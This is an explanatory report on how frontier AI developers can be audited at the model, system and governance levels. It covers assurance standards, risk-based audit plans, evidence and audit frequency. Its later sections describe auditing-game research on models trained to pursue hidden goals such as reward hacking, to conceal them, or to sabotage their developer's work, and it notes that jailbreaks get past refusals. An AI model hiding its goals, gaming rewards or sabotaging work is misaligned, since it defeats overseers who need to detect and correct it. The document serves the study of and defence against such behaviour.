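# Audit scope for frontier AI safety: model-level, system-level and governance-level controls compared

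## What an audit of an AI developer can examine

In an audit of an AI developer, a qualified person or firm examines evidence to establish whether the company's safety claims are accurate or its practices meet a stated standard. Most of the discussion concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as no more than a year behind the state of the art. It counts a company as a developer if it trains models from scratch or substantially extends an existing one, and excludes the many businesses that only build products on top of existing models.

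An auditor of an AI developer could examine the model, the software and security around it, or the people who decide what to release. No auditor has the time or access to examine everything closely, and specialists disagree about what to prioritize.

### One request, three layers

A model-level audit examines what a model (the trained network that produces a chatbot's answers) can do, what it tends to do, and whether the company's tests of it are any good. If someone asks for help with a biological weapon, for example, the model may refuse or comply. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past the training. A model that complies may still be no use because it does not know enough. The quality of the tests can be hard to judge. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers'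 industry body, gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may measure the ability to help build a weapon or only general microbiology.

A system-level audit examines the safeguards around the model, who has access to what, and how well staff respond when something goes wrong. If the model complies with a dangerous request, a classifier, which is a separate program that checks requests and answers for danger, may block the reply before the user sees it. A monitor may flag the account so that staff can close it. Either may miss the exchange. The company also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, because a thief who copies them can run the model without a classifier.

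A governance-level audit examines whether someone at the company judged the model and its safeguards fit for release, or whether the model was released on schedule without a clear decision. It covers who decides, what information they use, and whether anyone had the power to stop the launch. The same questions apply to internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff, which can begin well before public release.

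*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out this division into layers and groups classifiers with the model. But a company can replace a classifier or switch it off without changing the model, so classifiers fit better with the monitors and access controls.

Suppose the model complies with 1 in 100 disguised requests, and the classifier misses 1 in 20 dangerous answers in the company's own tests. If these failures are independent, 1 in 2,000 disguised requests gets through. But a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the classifier, and in the worst case the rate is 1 in 100, twenty times higher. A board that approved the release based on the lower figure would have relied on a number nobody had checked. An auditor who tests only the model, or only the classifier on ordinary examples, cannot tell which figure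 is closer to the truth.

### Audit, evaluation and assurance

Auditors use the word "control" for any measure that keeps a risk down, such as refusal training, a classifier or a required signature before release.

An evaluation measures something, such as how many of a thousand questions about weapons a model answers, or how well a company's incident procedures score. An audit may include evaluations, but it ends in a conclusion others can rely on about whether a claim is true or a standard is met. The count of answers becomes audit evidence once the auditor compares it with the company's published refusal rate and checks that the tested model is the one customers get. People in the field use these terms loosely. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) treats METR, a research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as an auditor, although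 METR does not regard itself as one.

An audit produces assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence the auditor has examined. ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for assurance work outside financial statements, defines two levels of assurance by the risk that the auditor passes a claim that is materially wrong (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, 2022). For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For example, after rerunning a sample of tests and checking the logs, the auditor might conclude that the classifier screens every conversation, as the company claims. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts more risk. After reading the test report and talking to the engineers, the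 auditor might state that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

The definitions attach no percentages to either grade, but a sampling example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the classifier fails to run on 2 per cent of conversations. An auditor who checks 25 conversations at random has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.98 to the power of 25). For an auditor who checks 150, the chance is about 5 per cent. Either could truthfully report finding no failures, so a reader of the report needs to know how many conversations the auditor checked.

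ISAE 3000 contains nothing about AI, but it is general enough to cover a claim about AI safety, since the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that the standard still applies to subjects other than past financial results and sustainability. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field still had no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Brundage's group has proposed a scale specific to AI developers, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to fill part of the gap.

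Financial auditing distinguishes between a control's design and its operation, and the distinction also suits audits of AI developers. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, the auditor tests whether a control would do its job if people followed it (design effectiveness) and whether it works that way in practice (operating effectiveness). For example, a developer might require the head of safety to sign before any release. This control is badly designed if it lets the product manager sign whenever the head of safety is away. Even a well-designed rule fails in operation if the head of safety signed each of the last four releases the day after launch.

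The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, reading the records, and having the auditor perform the control again. For a classifier, that last test would mean sending it forbidden requests. Asking staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion. Concluding that a control is failing takes less evidence than concluding that it works, although one lapse does not necessarily mean the control is ineffective.

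A company can limit what an auditor is able to conclude by choosing what to hand over. Policies and written procedures are enough to judge how controls are designed. Gomez and colleagues point out that to judge how controls operate in practice, the auditor also needs interviews and incident records, as well as logs for technical controls. They give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, where auditors who looked at actual practice found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

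### Inside and outside auditors, and the limits on both

Schuett distinguishes two meanings of internal audit. Loosely, it is any audit that insiders carry out. In corporate governance, it is a specific team that evaluates the company's risk management, control and governance, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Many firms place this team within the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who make the product, and they own its risks. The second line, typically risk and compliance staff, supports and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board whether the arrangement works. The team counts as internal more because of whom it reports to than who employs it, so a company may hire an outside firm to do this work.

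In a third-party audit, an outside organisation examines the company. Its scope differs from that of an internal audit because outsiders usually see less than employees, who can work within the company's own security systems on material it would hesitate to send elsewhere. But outsiders are more credible to the public, and senior management may capture the internal team that is meant to check it.

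Both kinds of auditor have to choose what to leave out. In an established internal audit function, the head of the team proposes a plan, usually for the next year, and the board approves it. The plan ranks the company's risks and assigns the available effort to the highest. At an AI developer, several resources are scarce at once.

The most obvious limit on an audit is time. Outside evaluators of frontier models have rarely had more than a few weeks, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues, whereas certification in aviation takes months. Expertise is also scarce, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can assess these models rigorously and securely. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team and cannot audit any role it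 lacks. On that view, a small team can examine only part of a developer's work, even if the contract covers more.

Audits can also create security risks. An auditor who studies a company's defences learns where they are weak, and an attacker could learn the same from carelessly stored notes. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The count covers third parties in general, so it is weak evidence about auditors in particular, but it gives security teams a reason to limit what they share. The usual safeguards are to log which files the auditor opens, split sensitive material among several auditors, and keep some documents in a supervised room.

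More documents would not necessarily help. Chiodo complains that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors need access to people. But every interview, walkthrough and request for records takes somebody away from other work, and Gomez and colleagues worry that frequent audits would wear staff down. At an AI developer, the staff with the answers are often the safety and security teams, so an audit takes time away from the work it is checking.

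### Safety frameworks and risk reports

An auditor needs criteria for judging the company's conduct. Some come from regulations such as the EU's AI Act, and others from industry practice. For frontier developers, the main source has been the companies' own documents.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Most follow a two-stage procedure described by the Frontier Model Forum. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a threshold, for example whether it could substantially assist someone in developing a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going further. The procedure therefore includes a model-level test, system-level safeguards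 and a governance-level decision. An auditor who confirms only that the company ran the test has not checked the safeguards or the decision, which are the more demanding parts of the commitment.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether the company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. The distinction matters when reading a favourable result, because a company can comply perfectly with a weak policy. Compliance can also be hard to establish. One method is to break the framework into specific controls and check each one, but this works only when the text is specific, and Brundage and colleagues find that companies' claims about how well their safeguards work are often too vague to verify.

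In a risk report, the developer argues, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of risk. Anthropic published a pilot report of this kind in 2025, on the risk of sabotage by its own models, and had METR review it. The reviewer has to follow the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Checking a list of controls does little to help with this. A report can fail even if every test it cites is accurate, because the results may not adequately support the conclusion.

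### What outsiders had examined by the end of 2025

Until then, most outside assessments covered little beyond models. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that assessors with non-public information mostly measured models' capabilities and, increasingly, their tendencies, with a focus on deception and on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Specialist firms such as Gray Swan and FAR.AI did try to break safeguards, and METR's review of the sabotage report went beyond running tests on a model. But few outsiders examined whether a company would notice a user who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

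This is a qualitative survey that relies on its authors' own experience where published sources ran out. Many of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they are well placed to know but also stand to gain if the work expands. Gomez and colleagues reached much the same view, finding that outside assurance covered specific technical claims and security certificates but showed little sign of extending to governance. The two papers are not fully independent, since Aidan Homewood co-wrote the survey and advised on the other. Neither paper can rule out that companies checked more than this internally without disclosing it.

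Outside examiners concentrated on models partly for convenience, but also because developers could argue that their models were not capable of giving serious help with a weapon. As long as that argument held, testing the model checked the central safety claim, and a leaky classifier or a careless release decision could do only limited harm. By the end of 2025 the argument was becoming harder to make. Models had begun to cross the thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in their developers' own frameworks, and the companies had responded with stronger safeguards. The case for those models' safety rests on the safeguards and the decision to release, which outsiders had examined least.

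## A proposal that rates the three layers

In their December 2025 paper on internal audit, Gomez and colleagues compared audits of the model, the safeguards and the company's decisions by what each costs, how much it disrupts and how long its results stay useful. These points matter to anyone dividing an audit budget between the three layers. The paper was written with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in mind, which many frontier developers have signed. The code's eighth commitment requires a company to make someone responsible for assuring the board that it manages its largest risks adequately, but the company decides who does this and how.

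Auditors usually sort their work by subject, such as staff, IT, cybersecurity or legal compliance. Gomez and colleagues regrouped it by where a catastrophe could start or be stopped: in the model, the systems around it or the decisions about it.

### The ratings and the reasons for them

The proposal rates each layer, and an audit combining all three, on assurance decay (how quickly findings lose relevance), cost, and friction with releases.

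| Audit | Assurance decay | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | High | High | High |
| System-level | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance-level | Low | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Low | High | Medium |

Model-level findings go out of date fastest because users keep inventing jailbreaks and developers keep changing their models. The audits are expensive because they require scarce specialists, dedicated test equipment and repeated testing. They cause friction because a release may have to wait for the results, and a late change to the model can mean running the tests again. The proposal qualifies its cost rating because many developers already have outsiders test their models before release, so much of what an audit needs is already in place and the extra cost is smaller.

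A model-level audit is useful because it examines the source of the danger, and a fix to the model carries over to every product that uses it. But models always fail to refuse some dangerous requests, and in a popular product a small failure rate can add up to a serious risk. A model-level audit also doesn't cover theft. Even if a model refuses every dangerous request, someone who steals its weights can retrain it to comply.

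System-level audits get a medium rating throughout. Companies change their logging and access controls through planned engineering projects, so findings last longer. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work with established methods, such as the US government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The audit touches critical infrastructure, but mostly outside a model's path to release. It also tests in live use whether the logs capture the conversations that matter, alerts lead to action, and the response team can contain an incident.

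A system-level audit cannot measure the danger that system-level controls have to contain. Suppose an auditor finds that monitors catch nine out of ten successful jailbreaks. The company would miss one a year if there were 10, but 1,000 if there were 10,000. The auditor needs model-level evidence to tell these cases apart, and governance-level evidence to judge whether the company should have released the model.

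Governance-level audits get the lowest ratings because, according to Gomez and colleagues, companies seldom change who has the authority to make decisions. The auditor mostly reads documents, interviews people and walks through procedures, without accessing any technical system. The weakness is that a company can have good committees and still have failing controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit bureau that had written policies but left a known software flaw unpatched. Companies can also abandon sound procedures under commercial pressure.

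A combined audit costs the most because it needs every kind of specialist, although the teams can share plans and evidence. Its friction is only medium because the auditor can schedule the parts to avoid critical moments in a release. The authors argue that its decay is low because controls in one layer can detect or make up for a weakness in another.

These ratings are judgements. The proposal gives reasons for them and cites earlier work, but it has no measurements of its own of audit costs, delays or how quickly findings go out of date. For the single layers, all three columns also follow the same order, so the table amounts to one ranking from hardest to easiest. The friction ratings are especially doubtful because the delay depends on what the auditor finds as well as which layer they audit. Schuett thinks an internal audit team would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment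 before the release of GPT-4, and that taking them to the board could have delayed the launch by weeks or months. An auditor who discovers that nobody approved a release could cause a similar delay without running any tests.

The table's biggest omission is a column for how much risk each audit might uncover. A planner who relied only on the table would devote all audit time to governance, which has the best rating on every criterion, yet the paper's sample audit plan includes no time for governance.

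### From a list of risks to an audit plan

The sample plan comes from an appendix on risk-based internal auditing. In this method, auditors spend their time where the residual risk, the risk that remains after existing controls, is highest. The main alternatives are to audit every department in rotation or to follow regulators' requirements.

The auditors begin by learning the company's strategy, its safety framework and how much risk it is willing to accept. They then draw up a risk register. The example in the appendix has five entries, three of which score 15: a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders using the model, theft of the weights by a state, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The risk that the company's own tests miss a dangerous capability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model by insiders scores 8. The register also shows whether each risk is rising and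 the date of its last assessment, which is missing for three of the five.

Next, the auditors list everything they could examine, which they call the audit universe. To build it, they trace how each risk could lead to harm and note where a control could stop it. For the cyberattack, the company should test whether the model could help an attacker, and someone should weigh the results before deciding whether to release it. After release, a classifier should block dangerous answers, monitoring should catch what the classifier misses, and the response team should contain the attack. Of these five candidates for an audit, Gomez and colleagues class the capability tests and the classifier as model-level, monitoring and incident response as system-level, and the release decision as governance-level.

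The head of internal audit then chooses audits from the list and assigns each one a quarter and a number of days in the plan that goes to the board. The sample plan gives 100 days to the tests for cyber capabilities, 100 to the classifier and 80 to incident response. It gives no days to the release decision or to protection of the weights, even though theft of the weights shares the top score in the register.

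This example is meant as an illustration and covers only nine months, so it is not a recommendation to ignore governance. But it shows how the method can undervalue a control that matters for several risks. The tests for cyber capabilities guard mainly against one risk, which scores 15, while the release decision guards against both the cyberattack and the weapons risk, which together score 30. Adding scores like this is crude, but a planner who considers one risk at a time will miss the overlap.

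After the fieldwork, the auditors report to management and the board, and later check that the company has fixed the problems. In the appendix's sample finding, incident logs do not keep enough of each conversation for an investigation because the company's standard retention rule deletes the data too soon. The appendix suggests keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. The logs belong to the system layer, but to fix them the company must decide, with legal review, how long it may store users' conversations. An auditor restricted to technical systems could find this problem but could not trace it to the retention rule.

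### Where one layer ends and another begins

An older scheme, proposed in *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), drew the boundaries differently, with governance, model and application audits. In the governance audit, the auditor reviews the procedures of the organisation that builds the model, records how the model was developed and maps who is responsible for what. The model audit takes place after initial training and tests properties such as truthfulness, robustness to unexpected input and how easily someone could extract the training data.

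The application audit covers products that other companies build on the model, such as a tool for screening job applicants. The auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and within the model's intended uses, then follows its effects on people after launch. Application auditors learn from the model audit which limitations to look for, and reports of harm from applications go back to the model's developer. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a way of acting on those reports.

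Mökander and colleagues focused mostly on harms such as discrimination, misinformation and leaks of personal data, which depend heavily on how a product uses the model. Gomez and colleagues focused on weapons, cyberattacks and models that act dangerously on their own. The developer controls much of the protection against those risks, so they replaced the application layer with a system layer that covers monitoring, access controls and the security of the weights. The older scheme had no obvious place for some of these. A governance auditor could review the rules on who may use the model, but "information security" in the model audit referred to extracting training data, not theft of the weights.

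The change also dropped the audit of applications that customers build on a developer's model. If a bank builds an agent on such a model and lets it make payments, the 2023 scheme would give the agent an application audit, while the newer one covers it only as customer usage that the developer may monitor. That is reasonable for an audit of the developer, but a good result on all three layers would be little evidence that the bank's agent is safe.

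The two schemes also differ on access. Mökander and colleagues say governance audits need the most, including access to staff, facilities, internal documents and details of the training data. Gomez and colleagues say governance audits depend least on sensitive technical material. The difference comes largely from what each audit includes. Mökander and colleagues' 2023 version is unlikely to be low-cost, because it examines how the company developed the model and how it handles risky projects it may not want to discuss in public.

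In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) extended the older scheme to systems that produce images, audio and code, and kept the same three layers. The layers overlap in both versions. For example, a governance audit covers how the company collected its training data, and a model audit covers the biases that data left in the model. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar also expect internal audits to have limited effect at companies under strong competitive pressure, because managers can ignore findings that threaten the business.

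Classifiers are the hardest case for the newer scheme. It is reasonable to group them with the model, as Gomez and colleagues do, because the same jailbreaks threaten both, the same specialists test both, and the results go out of date at a similar speed. But classifiers could also belong in the system layer, because an engineer can switch one off without changing the model. An auditor therefore has to check whether it runs on every conversation and who can disable it, as with a monitor or an access control.

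The layer to which classifiers are assigned has a large effect on any count of coverage. In the sample plan, 200 of the 280 days (71 per cent) are model-level. Moving classifiers to the system layer reduces that to 100 days (36 per cent), although the auditors would do the same work. The choice also affects the ratings. A medium rating for decay may suit access controls, but a classifier's test results can become outdated as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak. Planners would do better to rate individual controls, since any layer may contain some that age quickly and others that hardly change.

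### What evidence each layer needs

Homewood and colleagues sorted the information a reviewer might use into four types, and Gomez and colleagues matched the types to the layers.

| Evidence | Examples | Audits that depend on it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Governance-level | Low |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | System-level; supports the other two | Moderate |
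| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Governance-level and system-level | Medium to high |
| Technical | Weights, test results, system logs | Model-level and system-level | Highest |

Structural evidence shows how the company intends to govern itself, but an auditor can also use it to check what the company did. The paper suggests looking for a documented case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision, and searching unredacted board minutes for a release that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns.

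Procedural evidence is sometimes enough for a useful but narrow conclusion about a model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain it to a dangerous level of capability. METR reviewed documents describing the method and recommended changes, without access to the weights. A review like this can establish whether a test is well designed, but not whether the company ran it correctly or reported the right result.

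For that, the auditor needs technical evidence, which companies are most reluctant to share. Companies can limit what they expose. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a fixed period and at a restricted rate. Some checks need very little access. To confirm that the company deployed the same model it tested, an auditor can compare cryptographic fingerprints of the two sets of weights, which the company could compute on its own machines while the auditor watches. If a company refuses technical access even under such conditions, Gomez and colleagues say the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

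The four types in the table overlap. Both papers list logs as procedural evidence in one place and technical evidence in another. A record of who approved an access request is much less sensitive than a record of what users asked the model, so an access agreement needs to name the specific files.

The table also gives reason to doubt the low cost of governance audits. Organisation charts and policies are easy to read, but checking whether people follow them also requires walkthroughs and internal messages. Homewood and colleagues rate both as highly confidential, the same rating they give to system logs. The low cost rating is plausible for an audit of how governance is designed, but much less so for an audit of how it works in practice.

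### How often to audit each layer

An audit team has to decide how often to revise its plan and how often to repeat each audit. Revising the plan takes few resources, mainly the head of audit's time. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues show why a year can be too long. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

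Repeating an audit costs far more, so the recommended frequency varies by layer. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance and for stable safeguards such as core infrastructure. They suggest auditing models and the fastest-changing safeguards every three or six months, but only in cases such as a serious incident or a model that crosses a danger threshold. Few companies audit this often even in other high-risk industries, because each audit can take several weeks and a lot of staff time.

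An ad hoc review can cover any layer when something unexpected happens, such as a new type of jailbreak or a release without the required approval. It takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Continuous auditing, in which software checks controls automatically, is best suited to system-level controls and some technical signals close to the model. It spares staff repeated requests for records, but it is expensive to set up, and someone has to check the software itself.

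Auditing models on a fixed schedule works poorly. By the paper's figures, developers put out a major release about every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine roughly one in three. Quarterly audits could keep pace in theory, but two auditors sharing the sample plan's 100 days of capability tests would need ten weeks, nearly two-thirds of the time between releases.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives some direct evidence of how quickly model-level findings go out of date. Facchini tested language models for bias by asking them to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. When Facchini returned to them a year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the route used for the first audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference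 for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The successors to the missing models shared the preference, but its size and form had changed.

The general finding therefore lasted longer than the numbers. If the same is true of audits of dangerous capabilities, a finding that models of a certain kind can help with cyberattacks would remain useful for longer than a measured refusal rate of 99 per cent, and the high decay rating would suit the refusal rate better. The comparison is loose, because Facchini studied fairness from outside the companies and nobody was trying to make the bias worse. Jailbreakers work hard to make refusals fail, so refusal rates could go out of date faster than Facchini's numbers did.

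Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes instead of on a fixed date. A developer's own auditors are well placed to do this because they can learn about a change before it happens. Providers' published policies promise customers between zero and six months' notice, and in both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less than it had promised. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes setting the audit interval by the measured decay rate of each type of evidence. For governance, Gomez and colleagues offer only an argument that the rate is low.

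### Whether governance and combined findings really last

The paper recommends annual audits for governance on the grounds that oversight structures change slowly, but its own section on frequency contains evidence against this. It points out that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and warns that growth and reorganisation on this scale can make audit findings out of date well before the next annual audit, especially if the company creates new teams.

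Both can be true if they refer to different parts of governance. A board's legal power to stop a release may last for years, while a single reorganisation can end the head of safety's access to test results before launch without changing the board's powers. Leadership can also change suddenly. Schuett, who lists shifting governance structures among the obstacles to good assurance, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and that several directors then had to resign. An audit of that board in October would have been out of date by December. The low rating is reasonable for formal powers, but the way people use those powers needs checking more than once a year.

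The low decay rating for a combined audit has a different problem. The argument for it is that one layer can compensate for another, which is sometimes true. If a new jailbreak gets past the model's refusals, the classifier may still block the answer. A finding that the company has at least one working defence would then remain true. Monitoring may also alert the company that refusals have started to fail, so it knows to repeat the model tests.

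But the conclusion a board wants from a combined audit usually depends on all three layers. Suppose an auditor reports in January that the model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon, that the safeguards are strong enough for a model of that ability, and that the board approved the release on accurate information. In April, researchers find a way to get much better answers out of the model. The safeguards and the board's procedures have not changed, but the auditor judged both against an estimate of the model's danger that turned out to be too low, so the overall conclusion is now out of date along with the model tests.

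Gomez and colleagues effectively concede this when they say that system-level audits rely on the other layers to establish how much risk the safeguards must handle. A combined audit can reveal that dependence, which separate audits might miss, but it cannot keep the model test results valid for longer. The auditor could at least date each part of the conclusion and state which changes would require a new check. The board would then know in April that it could no longer rely on January's approval.

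## Model-level audits: experiments with hidden objectives

When an overall safety conclusion depends on model tests, it matters how often those tests miss a fault. This is almost impossible to measure on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what faults it has. An auditor who finds nothing may have examined a sound model or overlooked a fault. Researchers have therefore built models with a known fault, given them to auditors who do not know what it is, and counted how often the auditors find it. They call these exercises auditing games.

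### Three teams out of four

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. Developers usually train a chatbot with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Marks's group first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned a general goal of getting high scores and not just a few specific habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal.

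Four teams, who knew nothing about the goal or the training, had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that a person can label.

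The result suggests that an auditor with only a customer's access can miss a goal that a better-equipped auditor would find in days. The evidence is weak, though, because only one team worked without the weights and data, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also favoured anyone who could search the training data, since the researchers had planted the goal using documents that described it. A company that gave its model a bad goal by accident would have no such documents for an auditor to find.

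### Repeating the game with AI auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fix on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts would do about as well (1 − 0.87⁴ is 43 per cent), provided someone recognised the right answer among them. Many agents should have done better than that, so they probably missed the same things or lost correct answers in the pooling.

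The agents won mainly by using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and by searching the training data. This fits the result for the human teams. But Bricken and colleagues also used the game to develop their agent, which may have inflated its score.

One model with one hidden goal cannot show which kinds of access matter in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour was planted in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any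 guess was correct.

Black-box access lets auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect or change its internals. Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools of both kinds, and their results conflicted with those of the earlier game.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text outside any chat, with a helper model writing many openings | Black-box | 58.0% |
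| Model writes the user's side of the conversation, with the same kind of help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, with the same kind of help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The second technique, a black-box tool, makes the model write the user's messages. It helped an agent audit a model that gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this behaviour through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent used the technique, the model repeatedly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent investigated this pattern and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and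 14 of 16 on another.

White-box tools often failed because their output was noisy. Models under honesty steering (the last row of the table) often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. Sparse autoencoders sometimes revealed useful features. On one model, the agent used them to find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. With each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

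This does not show that a customer's access is enough. Two of the three best tools need control over the raw text the model receives, which a chat window does not give, so an auditor would have to ask the company for it. AuditBench also did not test searching the training data, which had helped in the earlier game. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often used its tools poorly. A stronger agent or a human specialist might get more out of the white-box tools.

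How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent for models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2 per cent for models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. In the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a commercial model does not know which group it resembles, so buying the tool that did best on average could waste money.

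### What a human reader added

In both of these studies the auditor was software. Anthropic has also tested the method it uses before its own releases, in which an AI agent produces test conversations and a person studies the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two without that training. The agent produced about 2,100 conversations. Sam Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

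On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost the evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary, because all five models behaved oddly in many small ways. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An outside auditor who received only a summary and average scores would probably have missed them, so an access agreement should include the conversations themselves.

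The sabotaging models misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's own work and much less on other tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had trained them on real records of how staff use the company's models. The researchers conclude that such a model would be hard to tell from a benign one without realistic tasks of the same kind. An outsider who relies on public test questions could examine the weights for weeks and never set a task that triggers the sabotage. The test was easier than it might have been, because nobody had trained these models to hide what they were doing.

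### From planted faults to ordinary training

A weakness of all these experiments is that researchers planted the faults deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a short period of extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more widely spread and harder to find. But researchers who want a difficult test train their models to conceal the fault, while a commercial model with a bad goal may never have been trained to conceal it. Planted faults could therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and nobody has a sample of natural ones for comparison.

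The auditors in these games also had a simpler task. The AuditBench agent knew that a behaviour had been planted, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. The success rates therefore do not carry over to commercial models, but they can still help an auditor choose between methods, because a method that misses a fault in a game could miss similar faults elsewhere.

Because detection rates vary so widely, a clean result may be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has one, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches hidden goals 86.6 per cent of the time, as the best tool did on the easiest group of AuditBench models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.5 per cent. If it catches them 22.2 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent.

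There is some evidence that the methods work on faults nobody planted. An agent that Bricken and colleagues built for Anthropic's audit of Claude 4 found several odd behaviours, including a tendency for conversations to drift into blissful spiritual language. Its success rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many other behaviours it missed.

### Whether a capability test can show that a model is safe

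A model-level audit also has to check the company's tests of dangerous capabilities. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something, but it is much harder to show that it cannot, because a failure may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts, gave the model the wrong tools or stopped too early. Specialists call this under-elicitation, and someone with more patience or skill may later get the dangerous answer out of the same model. Companies that want to release a model with light safeguards need to show that it lacks the dangerous capabilities.

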